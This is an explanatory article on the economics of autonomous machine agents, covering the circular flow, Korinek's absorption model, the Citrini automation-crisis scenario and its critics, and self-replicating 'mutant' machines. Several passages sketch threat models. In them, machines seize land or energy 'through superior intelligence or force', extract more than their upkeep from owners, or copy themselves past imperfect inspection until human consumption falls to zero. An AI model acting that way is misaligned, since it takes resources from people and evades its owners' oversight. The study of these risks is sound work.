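# Economic activity by autonomous machines and its relation to human consumption and material needs

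## What it would mean for machine production to separate from human needs

Economists usually treat production as a way to meet human wants. Farms, factories and offices turn labour, equipment and raw materials into things that people want, and machines count as equipment. This view would need revising if machines began to make economic decisions themselves. An autonomous machine agent is a software system or robot that makes and carries out economic decisions in pursuit of an objective, without a human approving each step. If such agents came to control mines, power stations, factories and bank accounts, could they go on producing, trading and growing even if people bought none of the output?

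Production is connected to people in at least three ways. People pay for output, they decide what it is for as customers, voters and owners of firms, and they live on part of it, such as food, housing and heat. "Separation" can mean the loss of any of these links, and writers on the subject do not always say which one they mean.

### Arthur's second economy

Machines already do a great deal of business with one another. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave an early description of this in *The second economy* (McKinsey Quarterly, October 2011). In one of his examples, a traveller puts a card into an airport check-in kiosk and gets a boarding pass three or four seconds later. In those seconds, computers check the flight, the traveller's history, the seat, the security lists and the onward connections, and they may adjust the seating to balance the aircraft. His other example is freight passing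 through Rotterdam, which people with clipboards and telephones used to register. Now each shipment passes through a radio scanner, and servers belonging to the shipper, the depots and the recipients jointly determine its route.

Arthur called this web of automatic dealings a second economy and estimated, very roughly, that it would be as large as the physical economy in about two decades. He called it autonomous only in the sense that people design it but do not run it. Every exchange in his examples starts with somebody who wants to fly or is waiting for a delivery, and that person's money pays for all the traffic between the servers. So the second economy is machine-to-machine business with all three links intact. Arthur was worried about jobs. Most people get their claim on output through wages, and he foresaw "prosperity without full access for many".

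### How an economy's output is divided

The circular flow of income is the usual model of how spending and production depend on each other. Firms pay households wages, interest, rent and profits. Households spend most of that income on what firms produce, and firms use the revenue to make the next round of payments. Some income returns to firms indirectly, through household savings that firms borrow to buy equipment and taxes that governments spend.

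Every purchase is also somebody's income, so statisticians can measure the same flow of money as spending or as income. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up spending on a country's output, and gross domestic income adds up what people and firms earn from producing it. The two totals should be equal, but imperfect data make them differ. In the third quarter of 2025, US GDP was $31.1 trillion and gross domestic income was $30.8 trillion, both at annual rates.

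On the spending side, an identity divides GDP among its uses:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

Here C is consumer spending, I is private investment, G is government spending on goods and services, X is exports and M is imports. Investment here means spending on newly produced goods that will be used in later production, such as machines, buildings and software, rather than buying shares. US GDP in 2025 was $30,767 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026). Consumer spending was $20,956 billion (68 percent), private investment was $5,463 billion (18 percent) and government spending was $5,275 billion (17 percent), while imports exceeded exports by $926 billion (3 percent).

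The relevant distinction here is between final consumption and investment, which those headings do not quite match. Final consumption covers goods and services that satisfy people's wants, whether households buy them or governments and charities provide them. Government spending includes both consumption, such as teachers' salaries, and investment, such as new roads. When government spending is divided this way, final consumption is about 82 percent of GDP and investment is about 21 percent, with 3 percent subtracted for net imports. Some investment benefits people directly rather than machines or firms, including the $1.2 trillion of private investment that goes to residential building.

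GDP excludes intermediate consumption, which is the goods and services that producers use up in making other things, such as the electricity that a steel mill burns. Statisticians leave it out because the price of the finished product already includes it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) put the gross output of all US industries at an annual rate of $53.5 trillion in the third quarter of 2025. Subtracting GDP leaves about $22.4 trillion, or 42 percent of gross output, as input to other production. Most of the activity in Arthur's second economy is of this kind. A large amount of trade between producers is therefore normal and does not show that production has separated from human needs.

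The identity that output equals consumption plus investment, government spending and net exports holds by definition, so it cannot settle whether production needs human buyers. If consumption, government spending and foreign trade are all zero, the accounts still balance, with investment equal to the whole of output. An economy that builds machines in order to build more machines is therefore possible in accounting terms. Whether anyone, or anything, would have a reason to keep it going depends on motives and ownership.

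### Three links that can break separately

*Where is technology taking the economy?* (Arthur, 2017) describes a thought experiment in which production loses its link to human spending but keeps its other links to human needs. Automatic processes provide everything, from food to entertainment, for free. There are no prices, jobs or wages, and GDP is zero. Yet people have all they need, and the processes exist to supply them. Arthur thinks real economies are heading that way, since free services such as email already replace priced ones such as post. The thought experiment is extreme, because land and energy would also have to be free, but it shows that people can stop buying without going short.

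Production can drift away from what people want even while they keep spending. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains how this can happen when AI agents act as "proxy consumers" and shop on people's behalf. Nobody can specify all their preferences in advance, so an agent's choices will differ somewhat from its user's. The user then gets a worse basket of goods at the going prices. If enough agents err, prices also stop reflecting what people want, and producers respond to the wrong signals.

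The agents' mistakes would not damage prices if each buyer were small relative to the market and the mistakes were independent and averaged out to zero. Many copies of one model would be unlikely to meet the second condition, and so would agents that a third party had learned to manipulate. Prices in such a market could be damaged even if every dollar came from a human account and everyone was well fed.

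Human purposes include those of owners. If a mining company's shareholders want it to spend all its profits on more mining robots, the robots serve a human purpose even though nobody consumes anything as a result. Production would begin to separate from human purposes if the robots kept expanding their operations against the shareholders' wishes, or after there were no shareholders left.

**Human material needs.** Suppose a few people own nearly all the machines and order a fleet of spacecraft, and the solar farms that power the shipyards take over cropland. People are still spending, and the machines produce what their owners want, but those with neither wages nor shares cannot afford to eat. Production has separated from their material needs but not from anyone else's, so it helps to ask whose needs an economy fails to meet. We may learn little about this from total output. Arthur divided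 US household income of $8.5 trillion among 116 million households and got $73,000 each, enough for a decent middle-class life. By that calculation, the economy already produces enough, and the problem is who gets access to what it produces.

### What machines themselves need

Machines would still depend on matter and energy under any of these separations. A robot factory that never sold anything to a person would need metals, land, electricity and a way to get rid of heat. These needs are distinct from human needs, though machines and people may well compete for the same resources.

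The economist Anton Korinek built a small model to study this. Standard economics, as Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, sets it out, treats people as agents who consume and supply labour, and machines as objects that receive investment and supply capital services. Korinek describes both in the same terms. Each type of entity supplies something to production, and each absorbs resources to maintain itself, improve itself or multiply. In simplified form:

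Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T)

Output Y depends on human labour Lʰ and machine labour Lᵐ, each multiplied by its productivity A, and on a factor T that nobody can reproduce, such as land or energy. All output goes to either human absorption Xʰ or machine absorption Xᵐ.

Korinek then examines which combinations of human and machine populations such an economy could sustain. When machines are not very productive, more machines mean fewer people, because both use the same resources. More productive machines can instead allow the economy to support a larger human population. Korinek also concludes that an economy of machines alone is possible if output stays above zero when Lʰ is zero, which requires machines to be able to do every job essential to production. The model does not establish whether machines will acquire that ability.

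The argument depends heavily on the factor T. If land and energy were unlimited, a machine economy that sold nothing to people could grow alongside the human one. But they are limited, and Korinek identifies the scarcity of such factors as the mechanism that endangers humanity, because machines might outbid people for them. Machine production could thus still affect people who were no longer its customers, through the price of electricity or land.

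"Absorption" describes what machines do with resources better than "consumption" because it does not suggest enjoyment. Korinek notes that absorbing resources "does not require consciousness". Arthur's McKinsey Quarterly essay includes a biological parallel, a bacterium that swims towards glucose without a brain. Likewise, a data centre could buy power to run more copies of a program without feeling anything. Whether a machine could have experiences, and whether its interests would then count, are serious questions, but the economics does not depend on the answers.

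In later slides on *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) relabelled the US accounts along these lines. Consumption became human absorption, at 68 percent of GDP in 2018, investment became machine absorption, at 18 percent, and government, at 17 percent, was shared. The rounded shares were the same in 2025, but machines may still have absorbed more of the economy's resources after seven years of heavy spending on AI. Korinek warns that most of what intelligent machines absorb is in intermediate spending, which GDP does not show. However, the relabelling also overstates machine absorption in one respect, because it includes new houses.

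### Tools, delegates and independent agents

Three kinds of machine could buy electricity for a furnace, and the electricity company might not notice any difference between them. A control system that switches the furnace on whenever power is cheap, following a rule an engineer wrote, is a tool. If the factory's owner tells a software agent to run the furnace at a profit, and the agent chooses suppliers and signs contracts, it is a delegate, because it has discretion but spends on a person's behalf. An independent agent would buy the power for an objective of its own, such as making parts for more machines like itself, with money that no person had a right to direct.

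Common definitions of an agent also don't distinguish delegates from independent agents. The Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article about Korinek's work, follows the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge in defining an intelligent agent as one that behaves autonomously, senses its environment and other agents, acts on its environment and is driven by goals. Both delegates and independent agents fit this definition. They differ in whose goals they pursue and who controls the resources.

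Hadfield and Koh describe two legal ways to make AI agents accountable. One is to register each agent to an identified person or company that is responsible for everything it does. This keeps the agent formally a delegate, but courts seldom hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and users now give agents instructions as broad as "go make $1 million". The other is to give agents legal personhood like that of a corporation. An agent could then sue and be sued, and it would need to own assets that a court could seize.

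However, a machine's legal status may not reflect how independent it is. A corporation owns property in its own name but still belongs to its shareholders, so an AI agent with legal personhood might likewise remain a delegate. A computer virus, Korinek's example of absorption outside the market, takes computing time and electricity without owning anything. A delegate may also pursue something other than what its principal asked for because, as Hadfield and Koh point out, developers cannot be sure what their systems are optimising.

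Machines might crowd out human consumption without anyone granting them money or rights. In a 2023 model by the economists Ely and Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh summarise, AI is a factor of production, like any other equipment, and can produce either a consumption good for people or copies of itself. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than one for one. If market participants cannot reliably tell these from sound machines, prices do not direct resources away from them. The mutants then spread, and in every stable equilibrium human consumption falls to zero. Because this result depends on the failure to tell the two kinds apart, better inspection would matter more here than rules about machine property.

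### Four views

There are roughly four views on whether machine production could separate from people. Some hold that production needs human buyers, because investment pays only if somebody eventually consumes what it yields. A second view, which includes Korinek's machine-only economy, is that machines can form a closed loop in which producers use all of one another's output and sell nothing to people. Others reply that as long as people own the machines, they will direct the returns towards things that people want. Still others fear that firms could drift away from human needs without anyone choosing it, because competition favours whichever firms grow fastest.

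The first two positions are both about spending, and they contradict each other. The argument from ownership is about purposes, so it is compatible with a closed loop. Machines could sell only to one another for decades while people owned all of them and chose each year to reinvest the profits.

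## The case that production cannot do without human buyers

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that consumption is "the sole end and purpose of all production". He was attacking laws that protected manufacturers at their customers' expense, so he was describing whom production ought to serve. Some people who worry about automation make a stronger claim, that production would stop if people could no longer afford the output. If they are right, even factories run by machines would depend on human spending.

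### From wages to sales

Firms produce in order to sell. Many of their customers are other firms, but a firm that buys steel or lorries uses them to make something it expects to sell, and most of these chains end with a household. Household spending makes up about two thirds of US GDP, and most households live mainly on wages. So if machines take over the work, households will no longer have wages to spend, and firms will lose the sales that made the machines worth buying.

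In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas quotes a version of this argument from Martin Ford, who writes about automation: people who rely on jobs "are the same individuals who buy the products produced". Imas illustrates it with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. The workers catch fish and pick coconuts with the owners' nets and ladders, and spend all their wages on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats ten of each a day and wants no more. When someone invents nets that work by themselves, the workers move to the coconut groves and fish gets cheaper, so they may even be better off. Then someone invents an automatic coconut picker, and the workers earn nothing. The owners still want only 200 items a day between them, so machines that could produce 10,000 stand idle.

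*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses competition to explain why firms would destroy their own market even if they could see it coming. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving in labour costs, but its rivals bear most of the lost sales. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and AI does the job for $30, so the firm saves $70. The worker replaces $30 of the lost income elsewhere and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If seven firms share that loss equally, each loses $5. The firm that replaced the worker is therefore $65 better off, while the industry as a whole gains only $35.

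In the model, each further job is harder to automate, and k measures how fast this difficulty grows. If s is the saving per job, ℓ the industry's lost sales and N the number of firms, the share of jobs that firms automate is:

- acting separately: (s − ℓ/N) / k
- maximising their joint profit: (s − ℓ) / k

With the numbers above, the firms automate nearly twice as many jobs as would be best for them as a group. The gap widens with more competitors, and a monopolist would have none. If AI were easy to install and the saving were smaller than the lost sales, every firm would replace its whole workforce and earn less than before. Firms that foresaw this would still automate, because automating is profitable for each firm whatever the others do.

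However, this does not show that production would stop. In the basic version, each firm makes a fixed amount, so lost spending lowers prices and profits but not output. That version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. The paper reports that firms still automate too much when owners do spend, but how far total demand falls depends on what owners do with their money.

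### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026 the same argument reached a much larger audience through *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (CitriniResearch, 2026), which circulated as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". CitriniResearch, an investment research firm, wrote it with Alap Shah, who suggested the idea. It is an imaginary memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic crisis, and its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

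The crisis begins when AI agents become good enough at office work for companies to cut staff. The software company ServiceNow, for example, charges its clients per user, so when those clients cut 15 percent of their workforce, they cancel 15 percent of their licences. ServiceNow responds by laying off 15 percent of its own staff and spending the savings on AI.

In the scenario, the people who lose their jobs then spend less. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. White-collar workers are half of the workforce but account for about three quarters of discretionary spending, so a 2 percent fall in their employment reduces that spending by 3 or 4 percent. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and buy more AI to protect their profit margins. This allows more layoffs, which reduce spending again.

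In the scenario, companies keep buying AI as their sales fall because they pay for it with money they save on wages. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, while its combined spending on the two has fallen from $105 million to $90 million. Chip makers therefore report record revenues during a recession. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2 percent, share prices are 38 percent below their October 2026 peak, and defaults on loans to software companies have spread the damage to lenders and insurers.

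The memo uses the term "ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". Its example is a cluster of chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan but, unlike them, does not buy restaurant meals or holidays. Taken literally, the idea is wrong, because whatever a buyer pays for the output is income for the cluster's owners, suppliers or staff. A more charitable reading is that the money bypasses most households and circulates among owners of computing equipment, who spend it on more computing equipment.

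That reading fits poorly with the claim that production needs human buyers. Early in the scenario, GDP grows quickly for about a year while real wages fall, because investment in AI makes up for weaker household spending. To explain the later collapse, the memo has to add other causes, such as bad loans and frightened savers.

### The Citadel reply and the economy since

Share prices fell in the week the scenario appeared. Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities responded with a note by Frank Flight, *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026). US unemployment was then 4.28 percent, and advertised jobs for software engineers, the people most exposed to coding agents, were up 11 percent on the year before. The share of adults who used AI daily at work was roughly stable, though a wave of displacement ought to have pushed it up sharply. Companies were investing about $650 billion a year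 in AI, or 2 percent of GDP, and data centre construction seemed to be raising employment among builders.

Flight also argued that automation would limit itself. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than companies use now. Its price would rise as firms competed for it, and they would keep people in any job where people were cheaper than machines. Flight concluded that AI would cause a lasting fall in demand only if adoption sped up greatly, machines replaced nearly all labour, computing power grew without limit, governments did nothing, and investment absorbed very little of the extra profit.

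Nine months later the evidence was less clear. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that unemployment was lower than when Flight wrote, but the rate had fallen because people left the workforce, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Employers had cut 6,000 jobs when analysts expected them to add about 90,000. Hourly wages had risen by 3 percent over the year and prices by 3.7 percent, so the average worker could buy slightly less. One economist nonetheless called the jobs report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI.

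*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) looks at whether the gains from automation reach people who will spend them. The evidence from early 2026 was mixed. According to the paper, output per hour in the first quarter was 2.9 percent higher than a year earlier, but real hourly pay fell by 0.5 percent during the quarter. AI's part in this is hard to find. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reported in July that Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, saw no significant effect on the US labour market.

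Citadel Securities has so far been right that there would be no sudden collapse, but the scenario does not include one by this date either. In the scenario, unemployment has still not jumped in late 2026, and the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, after two quarters of falling output. The scenario does include falling real wages, but an ordinary rise in inflation would also cause them.

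### Where the income goes

A stronger objection is that every dollar a firm earns goes to someone, as Albrecht (2026) points out in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*. The scenario leaves out where the money goes, but we can trace it for the company that cut its costs from $105 million to $90 million. Its employees lose $30 million, all of which goes to others. Its AI suppliers gain $15 million, which they pay to chip makers, electricity companies, builders and shareholders. The remaining $15 million is extra profit for the company's owners or, if competition forces prices down, a saving for its customers.

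Albrecht concludes that the scenario contradicts itself. In the scenario, consumer spending collapses because income has moved to the owners of capital, yet those owners are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which is also demand. Flight makes a similar point from the GDP identity, which implies that if output is rising, some kind of spending must be rising too.

This rules out ghost GDP in the literal sense, but not a slump. If owners save most of their new income and no firm wants to borrow it to build anything, goods go unsold, firms cut production, and incomes fall until people save no more than firms invest. The accounts balance throughout, as they did in the Great Depression. Flight's identity rules out demand falling while output rises, but it does not rule out the scenario's later stages, in which output falls too.

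A collapse therefore requires that people neither consume nor invest the income that machines generate. Albrecht thinks prices make this unlikely. When office work gets cheaper, customers have money left for other things, and new kinds of work appear. People would also still have a comparative advantage in something. If AI is 100 times better than people at coding but only ten times better at caring for patients, an hour it spends on care does the work of ten human hours but gives up coding that would take a person 100 hours, so it makes sense to leave the caring to people. People would then still have useful work to do, but the wage might be too low to live on.

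Albrecht also cites another critic of the scenario, Steinberg, who says that investing in AI makes sense only if someone has the income to buy what it produces. So the critics, like Citrini, expect production to depend on buyers, but they disagree with Citrini about whether those buyers will have money.

### When automation lowers output

Several economists have worked out what it would take for better machines to shrink an economy. Imas begins with a model in which firms produce only what consumers will buy, and nobody invests:

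Y = B / (1 − m)

Output is Y = B / (1 − m), where B is baseline consumption, the part that does not depend on current income, and m is the average share of each extra dollar that people spend. In this example, workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents, so m depends on how income is divided between them. If workers receive 60 percent of income, m is 0.62, and baseline consumption of 38 gives an output of 100.

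Now suppose AI cuts labour's share to 5 percent and prices fall by 30 percent. The average share spent drops to 0.235. Baseline consumption rises only to about 40, because Imas assumes that people soon have enough of everything, however cheap it gets. Output falls to about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before. Baseline consumption would have to double to prevent this fall.

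The result depends heavily on people wanting little extra consumption. With baseline consumption at 40, output in the model falls once labour's share drops below about 57 percent, even without near-total automation. If cheap goods and new products led people to want twice as much, the same loss of wages would barely reduce output. Imas doubts that wants have such a fixed limit, since earlier generations had never heard of air conditioning or video games.

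The other weak point is that the first version leaves out investment, which Imas adds in a second. Owners' savings can now pay for new equipment, and interest rates normally fall until firms want to borrow what people save. But rates cannot fall much below zero, because savers would then rather hold cash. In the example, investment is 15 percent of output before the change and would have to exceed 50 percent afterwards to keep output at 100. Imas considers that unrealistic unless many more profitable projects turn up, and output falls to about 37 instead.

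Automation would shrink the economy in this way only if income moved to people who spend little of it, those people wanted little more at lower prices, investment failed to absorb their savings at any interest rate the economy can reach, and governments failed to respond. Imas finds each of these conditions plausible alone but does not expect them all at once, and answers the title's question with "probably not". Imas considers slower growth more likely than negative growth.

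Output can also fall for reasons other than a shortage of buyers. Imas reviews *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save part of their wages, which funds the economy's equipment. As software lasts longer, firms need fewer programmers, wages fall and people save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level, while the stock of equipment shrinks by 65 percent. With a higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. The decline comes from too little saving, so encouraging people to spend more would not reverse it.

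In Casey Barkan's model (*Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, 2024), a lack of competition causes output to fall. One firm is the only seller of goods and the only employer. Households own no shares and live on wages. The firm has a fixed stock of equipment, which it can use with workers or, thanks to a new technology, without them.

Such a firm might choose to produce less because it can keep more of what it makes. Suppose it makes 100 units with workers and pays them 45 in wages, while machines alone could make 60. Replacing the workers cuts output by 40 units but raises what the firm keeps from 55 to 60. Barkan's own example is similar. Nothing changes until the new technology passes a threshold, and then employment drops to zero and output falls by about 40 percent. As the technology improves further, output rises again, and it passes its old level once the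 machines are about twice as productive as they were at the threshold.

The firm in this model still has customers, but it produces less because producing more would mean paying workers, and its owners keep what is left after wages. Competition would weaken this result, since a rival could hire the idle workers and sell what they made. New investment, which Barkan leaves out, would also weaken it. The recovery is the most relevant part here because it happens in an economy where nobody earns a wage.

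### The risk during the transition

Many forecasts of automation assume that demand would hold up, so they cannot be used to test whether it would. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), for instance, keeps output at its full potential throughout, which rules out a recession caused by layoffs. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) is more informative, because demand can either hold up or fall short in the same model economy. In this model, workers spend everything they earn, rich people save a growing share of their income, and wages adjust slowly.

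If the central bank does nothing as firms automate, consumption falls. Firms expect poor sales and invest less, so output falls even though productivity has risen. If the central bank instead lowers interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, the same technology causes a boom. Investment rises first, and workers' consumption follows, because their smaller share of a larger output is worth more than their old share.

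The central bank may find it hard to keep everyone in work. At first this requires lower real wages, and since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise. Later it may require an interest rate below zero, which the bank cannot deliver. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment to ease both problems. They do not claim that a slump is the most likely outcome.

The danger is therefore greatest if firms shed workers faster than investment and policy can adjust. Even without a slump, people could fare badly for a long time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, mentions the "Engels' pause" in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when output per person rose while wages stagnated. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, since production grew for decades without rising wages to buy the output.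 It also shows that output can grow without workers sharing in the gains.

None of this proves that production always needs human buyers. The collapse in Imas's second model happens because firms cannot find enough projects worth building, and Imas assumes that what is worth building depends on consumers. If machines needed mines, power stations and chip factories to make more machines, investment might well exceed half of output. The economists Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki studied whether such projects could stay profitable without households buying the final product, long before anyone applied the question to AI.

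## The case that machines can be each other's customers

The eventual buyer of what an investment produces may not have to be a person. Imas assumes that investment pays only if consumers eventually buy the output, but Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, rejects as a fallacy the idea that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods". A robot that buys a new motor is a customer of the motor factory. If the factory's machines spend the money on steel and electricity, the steelworks and the power station have customers too.

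Trade of this kind would separate production from human spending. Whether it also separated production from human purposes and material needs would depend on who controlled the machines and how much land and energy they used.

### People and machines in the same terms

Korinek's model describes both people and machines as entities that absorb resources and contribute to production. In the model, their numbers grow or shrink depending on how much they absorb.

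With the two populations written out, human and machine absorption together equal output:

xʰNʰ + xᵐNᵐ = Y

Nʰ and Nᵐ are the numbers of people and machines, and xʰ and xᵐ are the amounts each person and each machine absorbs. As before, output Y depends on labour L, productivity A and the fixed factor T.

A second equation governs how each population changes:

N′ = G(x) × N

N′ is the population in the next period, and G is a growth function. If G(x) is 1.1, the population grows by 10 percent. Subsistence, s, is the amount of absorption at which G equals 1 and the population stays steady. For people it includes food and housing, and for machines it includes power, repairs and replacement.

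The model also treats the behaviour of people and machines alike, whereas standard models describe people by their preferences and machines by their technology. Korinek points out that maximising satisfaction and maximising growth can have the same mathematics, so one model can cover both.

Horses fit the scheme well. For centuries they worked on farms and ate hay and oats, and farmers bred them as long as their work was worth more than their upkeep. Then tractors replaced them, and their numbers fell. Korinek cites the economist Wassily Leontief, who warned in 1983 that human labour could lose its importance in the same way.

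### When machines help people and when they compete

The absorption frontier is the set of all combinations of people and machines that an economy can sustain. Korinek's simplest example treats human and machine labour as interchangeable:

Y = T^α × (AʰLʰ + AᵐLᵐ)^(1−α)

In a competitive market, α is the share of output that goes to the owners of T. Suppose T is 100 units of land and α is one half. Suppose also that each person and each machine supplies one unit of labour and needs one unit of output to keep going. If people's productivity is 1, output is ten times the square root of total labour, with each machine's labour multiplied by its productivity. Without machines, the economy supports 100 people, who produce 100 units and use them all.

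A machine that is only as productive as a person would take one person's place, because the land can support 100 workers of either kind. Machines have to be much better than people before they make room for more of them. With 100 people already on the land, another worker adds only half a unit of output, so a machine must be twice as productive as a person just to cover its upkeep. In general, machines allow a larger human population when:

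(1 − α) × Aᵐ/sᵐ > Aʰ/sʰ

If machines are four times as productive as people, the economy could settle at any of these points, among others:

| Economy | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Largest possible human population | 133 | 67 | 200 |
| More machines | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| No people | 0 | 400 | 400 |

Each of the first 67 machines produces more than its upkeep uses, so together they let the economy support a third more people. Each machine after that produces less than its upkeep uses, which leaves less for people. Total output keeps rising down the table and is highest when no people are left, so one could not tell from rising GDP whether adding machines was increasing or reducing the number of people the economy could support.

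The example assumes, as Malthus did, that people multiply until they live at subsistence, which rich countries have not done for about two centuries. If the population stayed at 100, the gain would raise living standards instead. The best number of machines would then be 75, and each person would have 25 percent more.

These gains depend on who owns the land. In the economy with 133 people, a person's work earns a quarter of a unit, half of what it earned before there were machines. The other three quarters of each person's living comes from rent on the land, so anyone without land or another source of income would starve, even though this economy supports the most people. The machines earn exactly their upkeep. Korinek notes that they could be described as either human property or "emancipated but broke", since output is divided the same way in both cases.

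As machines acquire more of the fixed factor, they gain at people's expense. In the economy with 100 people and 200 machines, machines receive four ninths of the rent. Korinek suggests that machines might accumulate property because they are more productive or more patient than people, or might take resources through superior intelligence or force. A very capable machine might also extract more than its upkeep from its owner, as managers sometimes do from shareholders.

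Competition would be much milder if nothing were in fixed supply. *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity* (Korinek, 2018) describes a model, which Korinek developed with Joseph Stiglitz, in which machines can do any worker's job. If production needs only labour and machines, the economy can grow without limit, and workers need not become worse off even though labour's share of income falls to zero. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, its owners eventually receive all the gains and workers are worse off.

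Korinek also concludes that if machines keep improving forever, human wages and population will fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds. People could keep all the property and leave machines only their upkeep, which some of Korinek's policy proposals would partly bring about. Machines might have no use for the fixed factors that go into food, housing and other human goods. Or human labour might remain essential to something that machines need.

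Homes and data centres draw on the same power supply, so it is hard to rely on machines having no use for what people need. Mining and chip-making still need human labour, but that would stop being a safeguard if machines could do those jobs too.

The frontier compares economies that have already settled down, so it doesn't show how abruptly one might turn into another. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) addresses this with a model in which the resources that agents divert act as a "predator" on the surplus that would otherwise add to the economy's capital. It predicts a sudden breakdown rather than a slow decline, because agents that depend on one another would fail together. It also describes a stable outcome in which agents produce enough to cover their own costs and pay for a large rise in human consumption.

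### How an economy without people could work

The bottom row of the table shows a closed machine loop, in which 400 machines produce 400 units of output. Half of this is payment for their labour and half is rent on the land. If machines own the land, each has one unit to spend, exactly enough to cover its upkeep. All output has a buyer, and the buyers' spending provides the income for the next round, so the loop does not depend on expected human demand.

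If people owned the land, they would collect 200 units in rent. Each machine would then have only half of what it needed, and this economy could not last. Korinek's conclusion that a machine-only economy is possible therefore requires that machines can do every essential job and also control enough of the fixed factor, whether or not the law recognises them as owners.

In August 2018, Korinek called an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines" conceivable, and a month later called it possible. Both claims are about whether such an economy could exist, and the model does not estimate how likely it is to arise. The economy in the example only replaces what wears out. A theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann gives the fastest steady rate at which a closed loop could grow.

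In August 2026, Sahil Sharma argued that being a buyer is an accounting role that machines can fill. In the circular flow of income, a payment for a motor is revenue for the motor factory whether or not the payer enjoys having the motor. This argument counters the view that sales need human buyers by definition. It does not explain how machines would get money to spend, which is partly a question of ownership, a subject Sharma addresses in a separate theorem.

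### How copying could crowd out human consumption

The mutant machines that crowd out human consumption can spread even in an economy where people own everything. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model ordinary profit-seeking firms that use machines. People own the firms and the electricity, and want as many consumption goods as possible. Firms decide how much electricity each machine receives, but the machine's software determines how its output is divided. Each machine first makes a set number of new machines, then uses any remaining capacity to make goods for people.

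Each machine copies its software into the machines it builds. A machine that works as designed makes exactly one replacement for itself. If it produces 1.5 units of output, the replacement uses one unit and people get the other 0.5. If a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.1 new machines and only 0.4 units of consumption goods, its descendants inherit the error, and after ten generations there are about 2.6 of them for each original mutant.

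The supply of electricity is fixed, so as the number of machines grows, each one receives less and produces less. The economy stops growing when each machine produces just enough to replace itself, leaving nothing for people.

Whether this happens depends on what buyers can find out about a machine. If they can read its software perfectly, the price of a mutant can be zero. A firm that owns one then cannot earn enough from the few consumption goods the mutant makes to justify powering it, so mutants do not spread. If buyers cannot tell machines apart at all, mutants fetch the same price and receive the same amount of electricity as other machines, and they take over.

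The surprising result is for inspection that is good but imperfect. Ely and Szentes suppose that buyers see how many new machines the seller's machine made, with some error. To be cautious, they calculate how fast mutants would spread if all of a mutant's offspring were destroyed whenever its reading fell outside the normal range. For a mutant that makes h new machines, the number that survive is on average at least:

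h × (probability that the reading looks normal)

Suppose inspection readings can be wrong by up to a tenth of a machine, and small errors are more likely than large ones. Under one simple pattern of errors, a mutant that makes 1.01 new machines is detected only 0.5 percent of the time. About 1.005 of its offspring survive, so its line still grows. A mutant that makes 1.02 is detected four times as often, so its line does not grow. Halving the size of a small mutation halves its advantage but cuts its risk of detection to a quarter, so some mutation is always small enough to spread. Ely and Szentes use this argument to prove that even very accurate inspection leaves no stable equilibrium in which people consume anything.

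The proof concerns where the economy can settle, but the economy may take a very long time to get there. In the example, the mutant's numbers double in about 140 generations. If readings were ten times as accurate, the fastest-growing mutant that could survive inspection would take about 14,000 generations to double. People would have time to notice that consumption was falling, and could test whole lines of machines instead of relying on one reading at a time.

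The result also requires that firms use what they learn only to pay a suspicious machine less or give it less power, and not to rewrite its software. It also assumes that the total supply of electricity does not respond to its price, so owners keep providing it even when it earns them nothing, though real owners might well turn it off.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests three changes to the model. Mutants might find it harder to multiply if costs rose with scale, people and machines might agree on contracts that reward good behaviour, and mutants might spread at the expense of other machines instead of people. The first seems the weakest, because costs already rise in the model as more machines share the same electricity, and this stops the machines' growth only when consumption has reached zero. Higher costs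 would protect people only if they fell more heavily on mutants.

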